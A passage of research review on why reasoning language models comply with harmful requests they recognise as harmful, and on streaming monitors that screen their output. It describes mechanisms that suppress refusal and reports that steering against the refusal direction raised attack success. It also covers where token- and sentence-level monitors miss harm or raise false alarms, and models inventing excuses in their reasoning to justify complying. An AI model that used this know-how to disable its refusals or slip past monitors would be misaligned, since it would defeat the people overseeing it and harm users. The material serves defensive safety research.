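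Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found the same gap with plainly harmful requests. Chat models that had complied with under 5% of StrongReject requests complied with 60% to 95% after training in mathematical, scientific or code reasoning. Yet the retrained models called the same requests unsafe 95% to 99% of the time when asked. (The test had no harmless requests, so a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%.)

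If a model recognises harm but doesn't refuse, its developer doesn't need to teach it what harm is. An intervention should target the point between recognition and response where the refusal is lost. Two studies of the same DeepSeek models place that point at opposite ends of the reasoning trace.

### Two separate signals

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence that recognising harm differs from refusing. It compares a chat model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last of the fixed tokens that follow it. Activations clustered by whether the request was harmful at the first position, and by whether the model would refuse it at the second, a few tokens later. A harmful request that the model was about to accept therefore clustered with other harmful requests at the first position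 but with other accepted requests at the second.

Zhao and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the end of the instruction, much as Arditi and colleagues had extracted the refusal direction. Adding either direction to a harmless request can make the model refuse, so refusals alone don't distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

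The change to "Certainly" is the stronger result. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the paper pointed out that "No" is the correct answer for a harmless request but also sounds like a refusal, so a direction that only promotes refusing words would produce it too. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work at this shallow level.

The two signals may separate so easily because models acquire them at different times. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared stages of training in OLMo-3, whose developer also publishes unfinished versions. By the end of pretraining, the directions that encode moral content were almost the same as in the final model, with a cosine similarity of 0.999 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated). The refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the pretrained model,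 so most of it came from later safety training. Removing the refusal direction stopped the model's refusals and left its moral judgments almost unchanged.

Reblitz-Richardson also swapped activations between matched requests to see what refusal depended on. In OLMo-3, it depended on a narrow signal of harm, not on most of the moral content that the model used to judge right and wrong. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal depended on more of that content, so the finding may not hold for every model.

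Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tracked both signals over time in *What the model knows but does not say*. They gave 20 unsafe clinical requests, such as fabricating trial data, and 20 harmless questions to Gemma-3-27B. A second model translated Gemma's activations at each token into plain language, and a judge model labeled each description neutral, concerned or refusing.

Gemma refused 14 of the unsafe requests and complied with six. While it was reading, concern appeared for 11 of the 14 requests it later refused and for none of the harmless ones. Concern also appeared for the requests it complied with, so concern didn't predict whether Gemma would refuse. Descriptions of refusing appeared for only five of the 14 during reading, but for all 14 once Gemma began to answer. They never appeared in its answers to the other six.

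The study used only twenty unsafe requests, and the translating model may add ideas that aren't in its input. Gemma also answered without a separate reasoning trace, so the study can't show where a reasoning model loses a refusal. The results do suggest that a model can register concern about a request without ever forming a refusal.

### A drop at the end of the trace

In poorly aligned models, the refusal score from Yin and colleagues' probe reached a plateau about as high as in better-aligned models from the same family, then fell sharply at the last few tokens of the reasoning trace. These tokens close the trace and are nearly the same every time. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Well-aligned models, including Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

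Because the closing tokens hardly vary, information about the particular request has to reach them from earlier in the text. Attention heads, of which each layer has many, do this by copying information from earlier positions to the current one. Yin and colleagues isolated what each head added at the point of the drop and ran the probe on that alone:

s = w·Δh + b

Here Δh is the head's contribution to the activations, and w and b are the probe's weights. A low s means the head pushes towards compliance. Only a small share of heads, mostly in deeper layers, pushed strongly towards compliance. Yin and colleagues named these refusal suppression heads.

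Yin and colleagues then multiplied those heads' outputs by a factor γ. Setting γ to 0 for 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. Switching off 10% of the heads more than doubled the refusal score, but can make the model's text incoherent. The fall in attack success is more informative than the rise in refusal score, because they had used the refusal score to choose the heads. They didn't report whether the altered models also refused more harmless requests.

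Yin and colleagues regard switching off heads as impractical, because each head may serve other purposes and standard software doesn't support it. Their alternative, Cliff-as-a-Judge, uses the drop to choose training examples. Each example gets a misalignment score:

MS = I − I′

I is the refusal score on the plateau and I′ is the score at the end of the trace. If a model's score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 on one request and from 0.9 to 0.8 on another, the first example scores 0.7 and the second 0.1. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the 700 highest-scoring examples out of about 40,000. R1-8B and R1-7B are the Llama-based and Qwen-based DeepSeek models, and the percentages are attack success rates:

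| Training examples | R1-8B, JailbreakBench | R1-7B, JailbreakBench | R1-8B, WildJailbreak | R1-7B, WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 31.2% | 19.0% | 38.0% |
| 700 with the largest drop | 5.0% | 3.0% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| 5,600 chosen by a safety classifier | 4.0% | 1.5% | 6.5% | 1.8% |
| All 40,000 | 2.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The 700 examples produced most of the improvement and lowered scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, by about one point, compared with two to two and a half points for the full set. But the comparison did not include 700 examples chosen at random. Yong and Bach needed as few as 50 examples of safety reasoning to raise a retrained model's refusal rate above 95%, so a small random sample might have done well too.

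### A drop at the first token

Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, find the loss at the start of the trace and call it onset refusal collapse. They compared three distilled DeepSeek models with chat models from the same families, such as R1-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In each chat model, they identified 200 attention heads that contribute to refusal. By switching these off and recording how the activations changed, they obtained a refusal direction v_l for each layer l. The refusal signal at token t is the average projection onto these directions over all L layers:

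S_t = (1/L) · Σ_l h_{l,t} · v_l

The directions also worked in the reasoning models. Steering R1-8B along them lowered the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 45% to 21%, and steering it the opposite way raised the rate to 75%.

On harmful prompts, the signals of each pair stayed fairly close while the models processed the request. At the first generated token, the chat model's signal remained high and the reasoning model's fell. Yang and colleagues measure how much the gap G between the two signals widens at that token, relative to the signals' average size:

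R = (G₀ − G₋₁) / mean(|S|)

G₋₁ is the gap between the chat model's signal and the reasoning model's signal at the last token of the prompt, and G₀ is the same gap at the first generated token. R is the increase from G₋₁ to G₀, divided by the average absolute value of the four signals. For example, if the chat model's signal stays at 1.0 while the reasoning model's falls from 0.9 to −0.5, the gap grows from 0.1 to 1.5. The four signals have an average absolute value of 0.85, so R is about 165%. The measured values of R averaged 189% for R1-8B, 100% for R1-14B and 20% for R1-7B.

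Next, Yang and colleagues changed the first token of the reasoning trace. R1-8B normally opens with a word such as "Okay". Forcing it to open with "Safety" cut its attack success rate on StrongReject from 37.4% to 4.5%, and R1-7B's from 49.2% to 20.1%. Longer phrases weren't reliably better. The eight-token sentence from SAFEPATH lowered the rates only to 10.5% and 24.6%.

Since the best signal to insert may not correspond to any word, Yang and colleagues trained one. SafeToken is an extra token at the end of the prompt, represented by 4,096 numbers in R1-8B. They adjusted only these numbers, using 1,000 examples, and left the model itself unchanged. The first two rows below are attack success rates:

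| Test | R1-8B before | R1-8B after | R1-7B before | R1-7B after | Qwen3-8B before | Qwen3-8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject | 37.3% | 2.2% | 49.2% | 4.8% | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 50.8% | 23.2% | 52.7% | 24.9% | 39.8% | 16.4% |
| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 5.2% | 11.6% | 13.2% | 37.2% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| MATH500, problems solved | 75.2% | 75.2% | 78.4% | 82.0% | 79.6% | 82.8% |

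The result for R1-8B is good, although over-refusal doubled. R1-7B refused more than a third of the harmless prompts, which would be too many for most services. Even so, SafeToken compares well with SAFEPATH, which made R1-8B refuse 74.8% of the same prompts in these tests.

The token's position matters. When Yang and colleagues trained a token in the same way but placed it before the user's prompt, R1-8B's attack success rate was 41.9%, slightly higher than with no token.

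### What the two measurements can show

The studies disagree about the middle of the trace as well as its ends, though they may not be measuring the same thing. Yin and colleagues found that the refusal score stays high there, while Yang and colleagues found that the signal has already fallen and remains lower than it does with SafeToken.

Yin and colleagues trained their probe on the last layer at the last token before the response, and a low score there is good evidence that the model is about to comply. In the middle of a trace, the score is harder to interpret. Because of its training data, the probe may be responding to a harmful topic rather than a coming refusal. The plateau could then mean that the model recognises the harm, and the drop could partly reflect the probe starting to track the decision. Well-aligned models show no drop, but this doesn't settle the question, because a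 model that recognises harm and refuses would score high throughout, whichever of the two the probe tracks.

Yang and colleagues' measure has a different bias. They selected the heads by their effect on whether a chat model starts its answer with "Sure" or with "I", the usual first word of a refusal. A reasoning model is unlikely to start its trace with "I". R1-7B and R1-8B opened nearly all their traces with a word like "Okay", including traces that ended in refusal, so a low signal at the first token may reflect how reasoning models start a trace more than whether they will refuse. R1-8B's signal also fell on harmless prompts, and R1-7B's signal fell far less than R1-8B's even though R1-7B was the less safe of the two on StrongReject.

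Neither drop proves that the model lost a refusal at that point. The interventions are better evidence because they changed what the models did, but they don't show exactly where the fault is either. A safety word at the start might counteract a loss that would otherwise happen later, and switching off attention heads at the end might make up for a loss that happened earlier.

Still, both losses could be real. A chat model can refuse with its first word, whereas a reasoning model that opens with "Okay" has put off the decision and has another natural chance to refuse when the trace ends. If the trace has moved towards helping by then, the suppression heads could carry that shift into the answer, and the model would miss this chance too. Yin and colleagues found some support for such a link. When they cut traces short and made the model answer at once, the final drop was smaller and the model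 refused more often. The text of the trace therefore contributes to the loss, although the loss appears only at the end. This also fits Ri and colleagues' finding that a probe can often predict the outcome from the first token.

Researchers could test this by applying both measures to the same traces and combining the two interventions. If the early loss causes the late one, switching off the suppression heads should add little once the trace opens with a safety word. If switching them off still helps a lot, the losses are at least partly independent.

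Yong and Bach's work suggests that a refusal can also fade partway through a reasoning trace. They describe models that justify complying in their reasoning, for instance by assuming that someone who asks how to steal credit card details is a security professional. In more than 85% of such traces, the model also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. Yong and Bach followed one trace sentence by sentence in s1.1-7B, a Qwen model retrained to reason. Each new excuse weakened the model's internal signal of harm and strengthened its signal of compliance. Restoring the harm signal after an excuse could bring the refusal back.

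These excuses appeared in only 20% to 60% of the successful attacks, depending on the model, so they can't explain every failure. Writing a trace can also help a model keep refusing, as it did in the experiments by Yang, Meier and colleagues.

### Changing one early word

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *REACT*, give the clearest account of why the opening has so much influence. They changed a model's activations at a single token, then let it write the rest of the trace and the answer without further interference. The edit is

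h′ = h + g · α · δ

δ is a direction learned from pairs of safe and unsafe traces for the same prompt, and α sets the strength. The gate g is 1 if a simple classifier considers the request harmful and 0 otherwise. To compare positions, Zhang and colleagues left the gate out and learned a new direction for each of the first five tokens. They counted an output as safe only if both the trace and the answer were.

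R1-8B gave safe outputs to about 29% of StrongReject requests. Editing the first token raised that by 6 percentage points, editing the second by 41, and editing the third by 50. Editing the fourth or fifth added nothing, but those two results were misleading. When Zhang and colleagues applied the third token's direction at the fourth, it added 45 points, so the model was still steerable there and the direction learned for that position had been poor. When they used the third token's direction at every position, an edit added 27 to 55 points at each of the second to sixth tokens, but only 8 to 12 at the seventh to ninth.

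Most of the effect came through one word. R1-8B typically opens a trace with "Okay, so I'm", and the edit at "so" changed the next word from "I" to "the" in 94% of cases. Zhang and colleagues then tested the word and the activations separately:

| Change at the third token | Gain in safe outputs |
|---|---|
| Edit the activations and let the model continue | 50.7 points |
| Replace only the next word | 49.6 points |
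| Edit the activations but keep the original next word | −0.2 points |

Yamaguchi and colleagues had already found that this model tends to comply when its trace treats the task as its own and to refuse when the trace describes a user making a request. The opening "Okay, so I'm" treats the task as the model's own, while "Okay, so the" presumably often continues with "user".

This also explains why the first token can seem both important and unimportant. Editing the activations at "Okay" does little because it mainly affects the next token, which is usually a comma. Yang and colleagues instead replaced "Okay" itself, which changed how the trace began. When Zhang and colleagues made the trace start with a neutral phrase such as "First," the most effective position for an edit moved to the fourth token after the phrase.

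Unsafe output becomes easier to predict as it becomes harder to prevent. A probe that predicted unsafe outputs had an AUROC of 0.65 at the end of the prompt and 0.75 at the fifth token, but an edit made at the fifth token had about half the effect of the same edit made at the end of the prompt. A developer who intervenes where a probe is most accurate may therefore intervene too late.

With the gate, REACT raised R1-8B's safe outputs from 29% to 82%. Refusals of ordinary harmless instructions hardly changed, going from 5.3% to 5.4%, but without the gate they doubled to 10.7%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that look dangerous, which are harder to handle. A similar gated edit at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, raised safe outputs to 71%, so waiting for the third token helped but wasn't essential.

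Better-aligned models may gain less from such edits. Qwen3-8B already gave safe outputs to about 80% of the requests. An edit at its first token raised that rate by 6 points, and one at the fifth token lowered it by 5 points. All the large effects in REACT, and nearly all of those in the studies by Yin and Yang, come from small distilled models with weak safety training.

### When the model doesn't recognise the harm

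Getting a model to refuse requests it recognises as harmful can't help much if an attack stops it from recognising the harm. Yang and colleagues give this as the likely reason that SafeToken did worse on disguised requests. With SafeToken, 23.2% of WildJailbreak attacks still succeeded against R1-8B, compared with 2.2% of plain StrongReject requests. STAR-1, which retrains the whole model, reduced the WildJailbreak success rate to 7.8% but raised over-refusal to 25.2%.

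*HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress either the harmfulness signal or the refusal signal while the model processes the prompt, and that different kinds of attack do so in different ways. If only the refusal signal is suppressed, a developer can use the harmfulness signal directly. Zhao and colleagues' detector, Latent Guard, classifies requests by that signal. With Qwen2, it caught 75% of harmful requests disguised through persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier.

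If the harmfulness signal is missing too, the model needs another chance to recognise the harm. *HARC* fine-tunes models so that the two signals occur together in both the prompt and the response. It reports a better balance of safety, ability and usability than six other methods, without increasing over-refusal. Training on the response should help with disguised requests if supporters of backtracking are right that harm is easier to recognise in text the model has already written.

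## How much text a monitor must read before it can judge

If harm is easier to recognise in text that the model has already written, a monitor becomes more accurate by waiting to read more. But the user may read that extra text before the monitor reaches a verdict, unless the service delays showing it. A monitor that reads the whole response makes the fewest mistakes but gives the latest warning.

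### False alarms in a long text

A monitor that checks every 25 tokens makes 400 checks on a reasoning trace and answer of 10,000 tokens together. If each check of harmless text has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, as in the example for Any-Depth Alignment, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁴⁰⁰ = 33%

A monitor that checks a 10,000-token text every 25 tokens makes 400 checks. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the monitor would stop about a third of harmless texts. Anthropic's latest classifiers refuse about 0.05% of ordinary traffic. To match that rate over 400 checks, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in 800,000 checks. If it checked every token, the limit would be one in 20 million.

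Errors in neighbouring checks aren't independent, because those checks cover almost the same text. A monitor that misclassifies a chemistry lesson at one check will probably misclassify it at the next. The 400 checks still produce 0.4 false alarms per text on average, but the alarms fall in fewer texts. If they came in runs of ten, the monitor would stop about 4% of harmless texts, and if all 400 checks always agreed, it would stop only 0.1%. Correlation also concentrates the errors on particular users, so a chemistry teacher might lose several answers in a row while most users lose none.

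Developers can also require more evidence before stopping a text. If the monitor needs two alarms in a row and errors are independent, the share of harmless texts it stops falls from 33% to about 0.04%. Correlated errors remove most of that benefit. If half of all false alarms are immediately followed by another, the two-alarm rule lowers the share only from about 18% to about 10%. Averaging the scores of neighbouring tokens, as Anthropic does, similarly removes isolated spikes but not sustained errors.

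### Judging every token

The simplest streaming monitor is a classifier trained on complete responses and used to score unfinished ones. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Judgment to Interference* with classifiers of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Applied token by token, both caught over 98% of harmful responses, but they also stopped 21% and 37% of harmless ones. Applied to whole responses, they flagged only 2% and 7% of harmless ones.

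The alternative that Li, Sheng and colleagues propose, the Streaming Content Monitor, learns from labels on individual words. A language model first marks the harmful sentences in each training response, and the researchers then label every noun, verb and adjective in those sentences as harmful. The monitor also learns to judge the complete response, and it incurs a penalty if it rates a response harmful without rating any token in it harmful. In use, it scores only tokens, and it stops the response at the first token i for which

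Σ_{j≤i} 1[c_j ≥ θ] ≥ k

Here c_j is the score of token j, θ is a threshold, and the bracket counts 1 for each token whose score reaches θ. This delay-k rule stops the response at the k-th token flagged as harmful. As k rose from 1 to 10, precision (the share of stopped responses that were harmful) rose from about 84% to 98%, while recall (the share of harmful responses that the monitor stopped) fell from about 99% to 91%.

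With the best k, the streaming monitor was almost as accurate as a classifier that read the whole response. At 1.5 billion parameters, the monitor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 97.9%, compared with 98.2% for the classifier. The monitor stopped harmful responses after 18% of their tokens on average.

This was somewhat easier in the test than it would be in practice. Harmful responses in the dataset average about 416 words and harmless ones about 216, so the monitor gets nearly twice as many chances to reach k on a harmful response.

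The delay-k count also never returns to zero, so false alarms add up over long texts. Suppose k is 10 and each harmless token has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm. A 400-token response would almost never reach ten false alarms. A 10,000-token trace would have ten on average, and the monitor would stop it about 54% of the time. A developer using the rule on reasoning traces would have to raise k with the length of the text or count only recent alarms.

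Qwen3Guard-Stream avoids this build-up by requiring two flagged tokens in a row. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) also label the training data differently. They cut each harmful response after every token and have several models continue it. They mark harm as starting at the first token where at least 85% of the continuations are unsafe or controversial and a judge model finds the text so far unsafe. Without the judge, the method would label harmless openings as harmful because models happened to continue them badly.

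On English responses, the 4-billion-parameter streaming version averaged an F1 of 81.8%, compared with 83.7% for a related model that reads the complete text. The streaming version processes each token only once. Rerunning the full-text model from the start every 32 tokens would require processing about 1.6 million tokens for a 10,000-token trace.

Both of these monitors are separate models. Kelp, which Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Kelp*, instead reads the activations of the model it protects, as a linear probe does. Unlike a simple probe, it also carries a memory from token to token:

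s_t = (1 − z_t) · s_{t−1} + z_t · ŝ_t

s is the memory, ŝ_t is a proposed replacement based on the current token, and z_t, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the old memory to overwrite. (A small extrapolation step follows.) Kelp has 20 million parameters and adds 0.42 milliseconds per token, which lengthened generation by 1.9% in a test with 1,024 output tokens.

Kelp's training data is labelled only by whether a whole response is harmful. Li, Wu and colleagues therefore train it to rate the first ten tokens harmless and the last ten according to the label, and penalise scores that fluctuate or drop between those two stretches. On responses to the WildGuard prompts, a standard safety set, its F1 was 84.6% when only the last token counted and 83.3% when any token could raise the alarm. With ordinary training, the same network judged finished responses about as well, scoring 84.3% at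 the last token, but its 50.9% when any token counted makes it useless for monitoring a response as it streams.

### Stopping before the harm begins

A monitor can stop a response early without having understood it. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses and compared its position with where each monitor stopped. The Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream tended to stop before any harm appeared. Fang and colleagues think these monitors react to keywords.

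Stopping a response early protects the user if the rest would have been harmful, but a harmless response may open with the same words. Stopping a harmful response after reading only 18% of it is therefore a good result only if the monitor also lets similar harmless responses continue.

Fang and colleagues' method tracks features inside an existing full-text monitor, and it stopped closer to the points that humans had marked. Its average F1 on responses was 84.3%, against 77.0% for the best other streaming monitor. But the whole lead comes from one test, SafeRLHF, where it scored 88.8% and no other monitor reached 64%. On BeaverTails, another set of responses, it did worse than Qwen3Guard-Stream.

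### Releasing one sentence at a time

A single token often means little by itself, and a monitor that waits for the full response judges it too late. As a compromise, *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks the response after each sentence. Software buffers the model's tokens until a sentence ends. A 4-billion-parameter monitor then reads the user's request and the response so far, while the model writes the next sentence. The user sees a sentence only after the monitor has approved it.

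Across five tests, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful responses within two sentences and stopped 7.41% of harmless ones. On complete responses, its average F1 was 88.7%, about the same as the 88.5% of the full-text Qwen3Guard. Before stopping a harmful response, it read a share of the text that ranged from 5% on WildGuardTest to 27% on BeaverTails.

Much of this comes from training on unfinished text. When Yu and colleagues trained the monitor only on complete responses, it caught 61.3% of harmful WildGuardTest responses within two sentences. Adding partial responses to the training data raised that to 88.7%. General ability did not make up for a lack of such training. GPT-5.5, used as a monitor without further training, stopped 24.6% of harmless responses on BeaverTails, while SentGuard stopped 7.9%.

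Checking a sentence takes 36 milliseconds, but the model can write the next sentence in the meantime. At 160 tokens per second, an average ten-token sentence takes 62.5 milliseconds to write, so only the last check adds delay. For a response of 16 sentences, the total delay is 36 milliseconds, compared with 576 if the model paused for every check. At 320 tokens per second, checking a sentence takes slightly longer than writing one, and the total delay rises to 102.5 milliseconds.

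Those figures describe when the whole response is finished. Users are more likely to notice the time to first token, and a buffer always increases it. If the software holds back B tokens, the model writes v tokens per second and a check takes c seconds, the extra wait is about

(B − 1) / v + c

At 50 tokens per second, holding back the first sentence for a monitor to read delays the visible text by about 0.2 seconds if the sentence has ten tokens, and by about 0.8 seconds if it has 40. Holding back a complete 600-token answer would delay it by 12 seconds. With a reasoning model, the user already waits more than three minutes for a hidden trace of 10,000 tokens. The monitor can read the whole trace in that time, and buffering one sentence at the start of the answer adds almost nothing to the wait.

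A buffer also lets software replace bad text before anyone reads it. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues combined Qwen3Guard-Stream with a 40-token buffer and a program that discards flagged text and has the model try again, up to five times. On disguised requests, most of them harmful, the share of safe responses from Qwen3-4B rose from 47.5% to 85.7% with thinking off and from 43.8% to 72.0% with thinking on. Users waited an average of 70 extra tokens with thinking off and 101 with it on, or about 1.4 and 2 seconds at 50 tokens per second. Reset tokens delay Llama users by a similar amount, but this method doesn't require retraining the original model.

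A service that shows text as the model generates it can remove that text only after the user has had a chance to read it. In January 2025, the Guardian reported that DeepSeek's chat app had begun to answer a user's question about free speech in China, then erased the answer and suggested another subject. Software outside the model presumably erased it. The topic was politically sensitive rather than dangerous, but erasing a dangerous procedure this way would be just as late.

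### Predicting what comes next

Some flagged text is ambiguous only because the rest hasn't appeared yet. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a phrase about how to overdose, which may belong to advice on preventing overdoses. The system starts with the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream classifier (0.6 billion parameters). When that classifier flags a token, a second copy with an added reasoning module predicts how the text will continue, reasons about the whole and gives its own verdict. The system stops the response only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

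As in Anthropic's cascade, a second verdict can remove false alarms but can also let through harmful texts that the first classifier caught. The results below are for responses by GPT-4o. YuFeng-XGuard and GuardReasoner are small monitors that read the complete response before giving a verdict.

| Monitor | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, 0.6B | 17.2% | 28.4% |
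| FreoStream without the second verdict | 12.0% | 28.7% |
| FreoStream | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| YuFeng-XGuard, 0.6B | 22.1% | 10.6% |
| GuardReasoner, 1B | 20.3% | 13.7% |

The second verdict removed about three-quarters of the needless refusals, while attack success rose by only half a percentage point. FreoStream also beat both full-text monitors on both measures. A monitor can evidently reduce false alarms by reasoning more about the text it has, as well as by waiting for more text.

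The second copy can write up to 1,024 tokens before it reaches a verdict, while the original model keeps writing. Wang and colleagues report a total running time close to that of Qwen3Guard-Stream alone. But if a verdict takes one second and the original model writes 50 tokens per second, another 50 tokens either reach the user or wait in a buffer. The design therefore suits a service that already holds some text back.

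### How close streaming has come to reading everything

The newest systems again judge each token, using the protected model's own activations. *ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a monitor that checks every token before the user sees it. Like Kelp, the monitor keeps a memory, but it also chooses for each token which four of the model's layers to read.

ADTGuard learns where harm begins from its own earlier estimates. In the first pass over the training data, every token of a harmful response counts as harmful. In later passes, the target for token t is

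q_t = β + (1 − β) · c_t

Here c_t is the share of the risk score's total rise that had occurred by token t in the previous pass, and β falls from 1 to 0 during training. If the scores at four tokens were 0, 0, 0.4 and 0.8, then c_t is 0, 0, 0.5 and 1. With β at 0.25, the new targets are 0.25, 0.25, 0.63 and 1, so the opening no longer counts as fully harmful. On one test, this reduced false alarms from 137 to 38 but increased missed responses from 10 to 31.

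Wei, Yang and colleagues compared ADTGuard with other monitors after training each one on data from the same source as the test data. The figures are F1 scores for harmful responses. The full-text column counts only the verdict on the finished response, while the other columns count an alarm raised at any point.

| Test | Qwen3Guard, full text | Qwen3Guard-Stream | SentGuard | ADTGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
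| S-Eval | 93.4% | 92.8% | 82.9% | 93.6% |
| WildGuard prompts, new responses | 85.9% | 80.8% | 74.9% | 85.9% |
| AEGIS2.0 | 86.5% | 86.3% | 85.0% | 86.8% |
| BeaverTails | 87.2% | 86.7% | 86.2% | 87.4% |
| WildGuard, original responses | 78.9% | 78.3% | 75.6% | 73.9% |

ADTGuard matched the full-text monitor on four of the five tests and fell five points behind on the last. So a monitor can now judge ordinary responses early without losing much accuracy. SentGuard scored low on the first two tests partly because the set-up made it judge every ten tokens instead of at the ends of sentences.

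There is some doubt about ADTGuard's lead over Kelp. On the new responses to WildGuard prompts, Wei, Yang and colleagues report 85.9% for ADTGuard and 60.1% for a Kelp monitor they trained on the base version of Qwen3-8B. Li, Wu and colleagues had reported 83.3% for Kelp on the same benchmark using the chat version. ADTGuard is also slower, adding 2.33 milliseconds per token, or 12.4% of the total time in its test.

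PGuard, a November 2026 system from the Chinese company Alibaba, addresses computing time and false alarms more directly. It also reads the protected model's activations, and it added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the running time of a 122-billion-parameter model. A developer can set it to issue a score only every few tokens while its memory still processes every token (Alibaba AAIG, 2026, *PGuard*). Alibaba offers this option to save computing time, but it also gives the monitor fewer chances to raise a false alarm. Flagged text can go to a separate reasoning monitor for a second check, much as in FreoStream or Anthropic's cascade. On users' text queries, PGuard averaged an F1 of 83.6%, slightly below the best separate monitors.

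F1 scores on these tests are a poor guide to how many ordinary users a monitor would interrupt, because harmful responses are far more common in the tests than in real traffic. The 7-billion-parameter Streaming Content Monitor caught 97.2% of harmful responses and stopped 2.3% of harmless ones. If one response in a thousand were harmful, then out of 100,000 responses it would stop about 97 harmful and 2,280 harmless ones, so only 4% of its stops would be justified. Everyday text is easier to classify than test data, so the monitor should stop a smaller share of harmless responses in real use, but that share would have to be about a fiftieth of the test figure to match the 0.05% that Anthropic measured on its own traffic.

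### Long reasoning traces

Qwen3Guard-Stream is the only monitor with a clear test on traces from full reasoning models. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues used 813 samples with only a final response and 569 that also had a trace. In 86.0% of the response-only samples, the first token the monitor flagged fell in the sentence that human annotators had marked. In the samples with traces, it caught the harm within 128 tokens only 66.8% of the time, even though that is a much looser standard than one sentence. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the informal, unstructured style of traces.

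On a test set of reasoning output, the 4-billion-parameter streaming monitor did no worse than its full-text counterpart, scoring 85.4% against 84.0%. The difficulty seems to be finding where the harm starts. This difficulty matters less if the service hides the trace, because the monitor can then reach its verdict any time before the answer begins.

SentGuard's own test set also includes reasoning before the answer, but the texts are short. SentGuard read 9% of each harmful text and saved 164 tokens on average, which implies a length of about 180 tokens. The experiments with the Streaming Content Monitor, Kelp and ADTGuard used ordinary responses capped at 4,096 tokens. FreoStream's tests included responses by DeepSeek-R1, but Wang and colleagues leave longer texts to future work. Alibaba's summary of PGuard's tests lists jailbreaks, many languages and real traffic, but not reasoning traces.

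None of these results shows how many harmless traces of 10,000 tokens a monitor would stop. A developer can't calculate that from the error rate per token without knowing how strongly the errors are correlated, but can measure it directly by running the monitor over many complete, harmless traces and counting those that raise at least one alarm.

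## Whether the reasoning itself may contain harmful content

In the cleaning-products example, a user who can read the trace may see dangerous quantities before the model refuses. If the trace is private, the refusal still comes in time to keep the quantities from the user, and working them out may have helped the model identify the danger.

Whether the trace may contain harmful content affects how the methods compare. RECAP and Self-ReSET reward a model for recovering from a harmful start to its trace, which doesn't help if a user has already read that start. RAPO's opening safety paragraph is partly meant to avoid this problem. Zhang and colleagues counted REACT's outputs as safe only if the trace was safe too.

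### Refusals that follow a harmful trace

An early measurement came from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models*, published in February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1. They gave harmful requests to R1 and to R1-70B, a Llama model trained on R1's traces. GPT-4o then judged the trace and the final answer separately, using the same instructions for both. On most of the tests, text counted as safe only if it contained nothing that would help with the harmful request. The figures are the shares judged safe:

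| Requests | R1, answers | R1, traces | R1-70B, answers | R1-70B, traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of laws and company policies (AirBench) | 51.6% | 48.5% | 46.0% | 40.4% |
| Help with cyberattacks (MITRE) | 7.4% | 4.8% | 22.3% | 20.2% |
| Misuse of a tool that runs code | 49.6% | 38.9% | 43.2% | 35.0% |
| Disguised requests (WildGuard) | 33.2% | 18.9% | 28.7% | 15.3% |

The traces were less safe than the answers in every case, and the gap was largest on disguised requests. On those, 33.2% of R1's answers were safe but only 18.9% of its traces were, so at least 14.3% of requests produced a safe answer after an unsafe trace. This means at least 43% of the safe answers followed an unsafe trace. On AirBench, the same calculation gives only 6%.

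Zhou and colleagues found two main patterns behind these cases. In the more serious one, the model listed methods that would help the user, identified the request as illegal only at the end, and then refused. In the other, it identified the problem early and planned a safer answer, but mentioned some related general information while doing so. Developers want this second pattern from a model that looks for a safe but useful answer, so a strict judge somewhat overstates how harmful the traces are. Traces are also often longer than answers, so the judge has more text in which to find something helpful.

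R1 had little safety training, and these results are nearly two years old. Newer measurements cover more models and grade the severity of the harm. Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Risk*, gave about 41,000 prompts to each of 15 reasoning models. Two judge models scored every trace and answer from 1 (no concern) to 5 (severe) on each of 20 safety principles, such as preventing physical harm and complying with the law. If M is the highest of the 20 scores, a *leak* is a case where

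M(trace) ≥ 4 and M(answer) < 4

An *escape* is the reverse of a leak, a harmless-looking trace followed by a harmful answer. Catching both requires checking the trace as well as the answer, because a leak is visible only in the trace and an escape only in the answer.

Average severity was higher for traces than for answers in all 15 models, but the differences were tiny. The largest, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 0.028 points on the five-point scale. Because that is an average over 20 principles, it could reflect a difference of about half a point on one principle in every prompt, or a jump from 1 to 5 on one principle in one prompt out of seven. The severe cases were concentrated in three small models, two of them distilled from R1. For the Claude models, the "traces" were probably summaries, since Anthropic doesn't release the raw text, and the raw traces could be worse.

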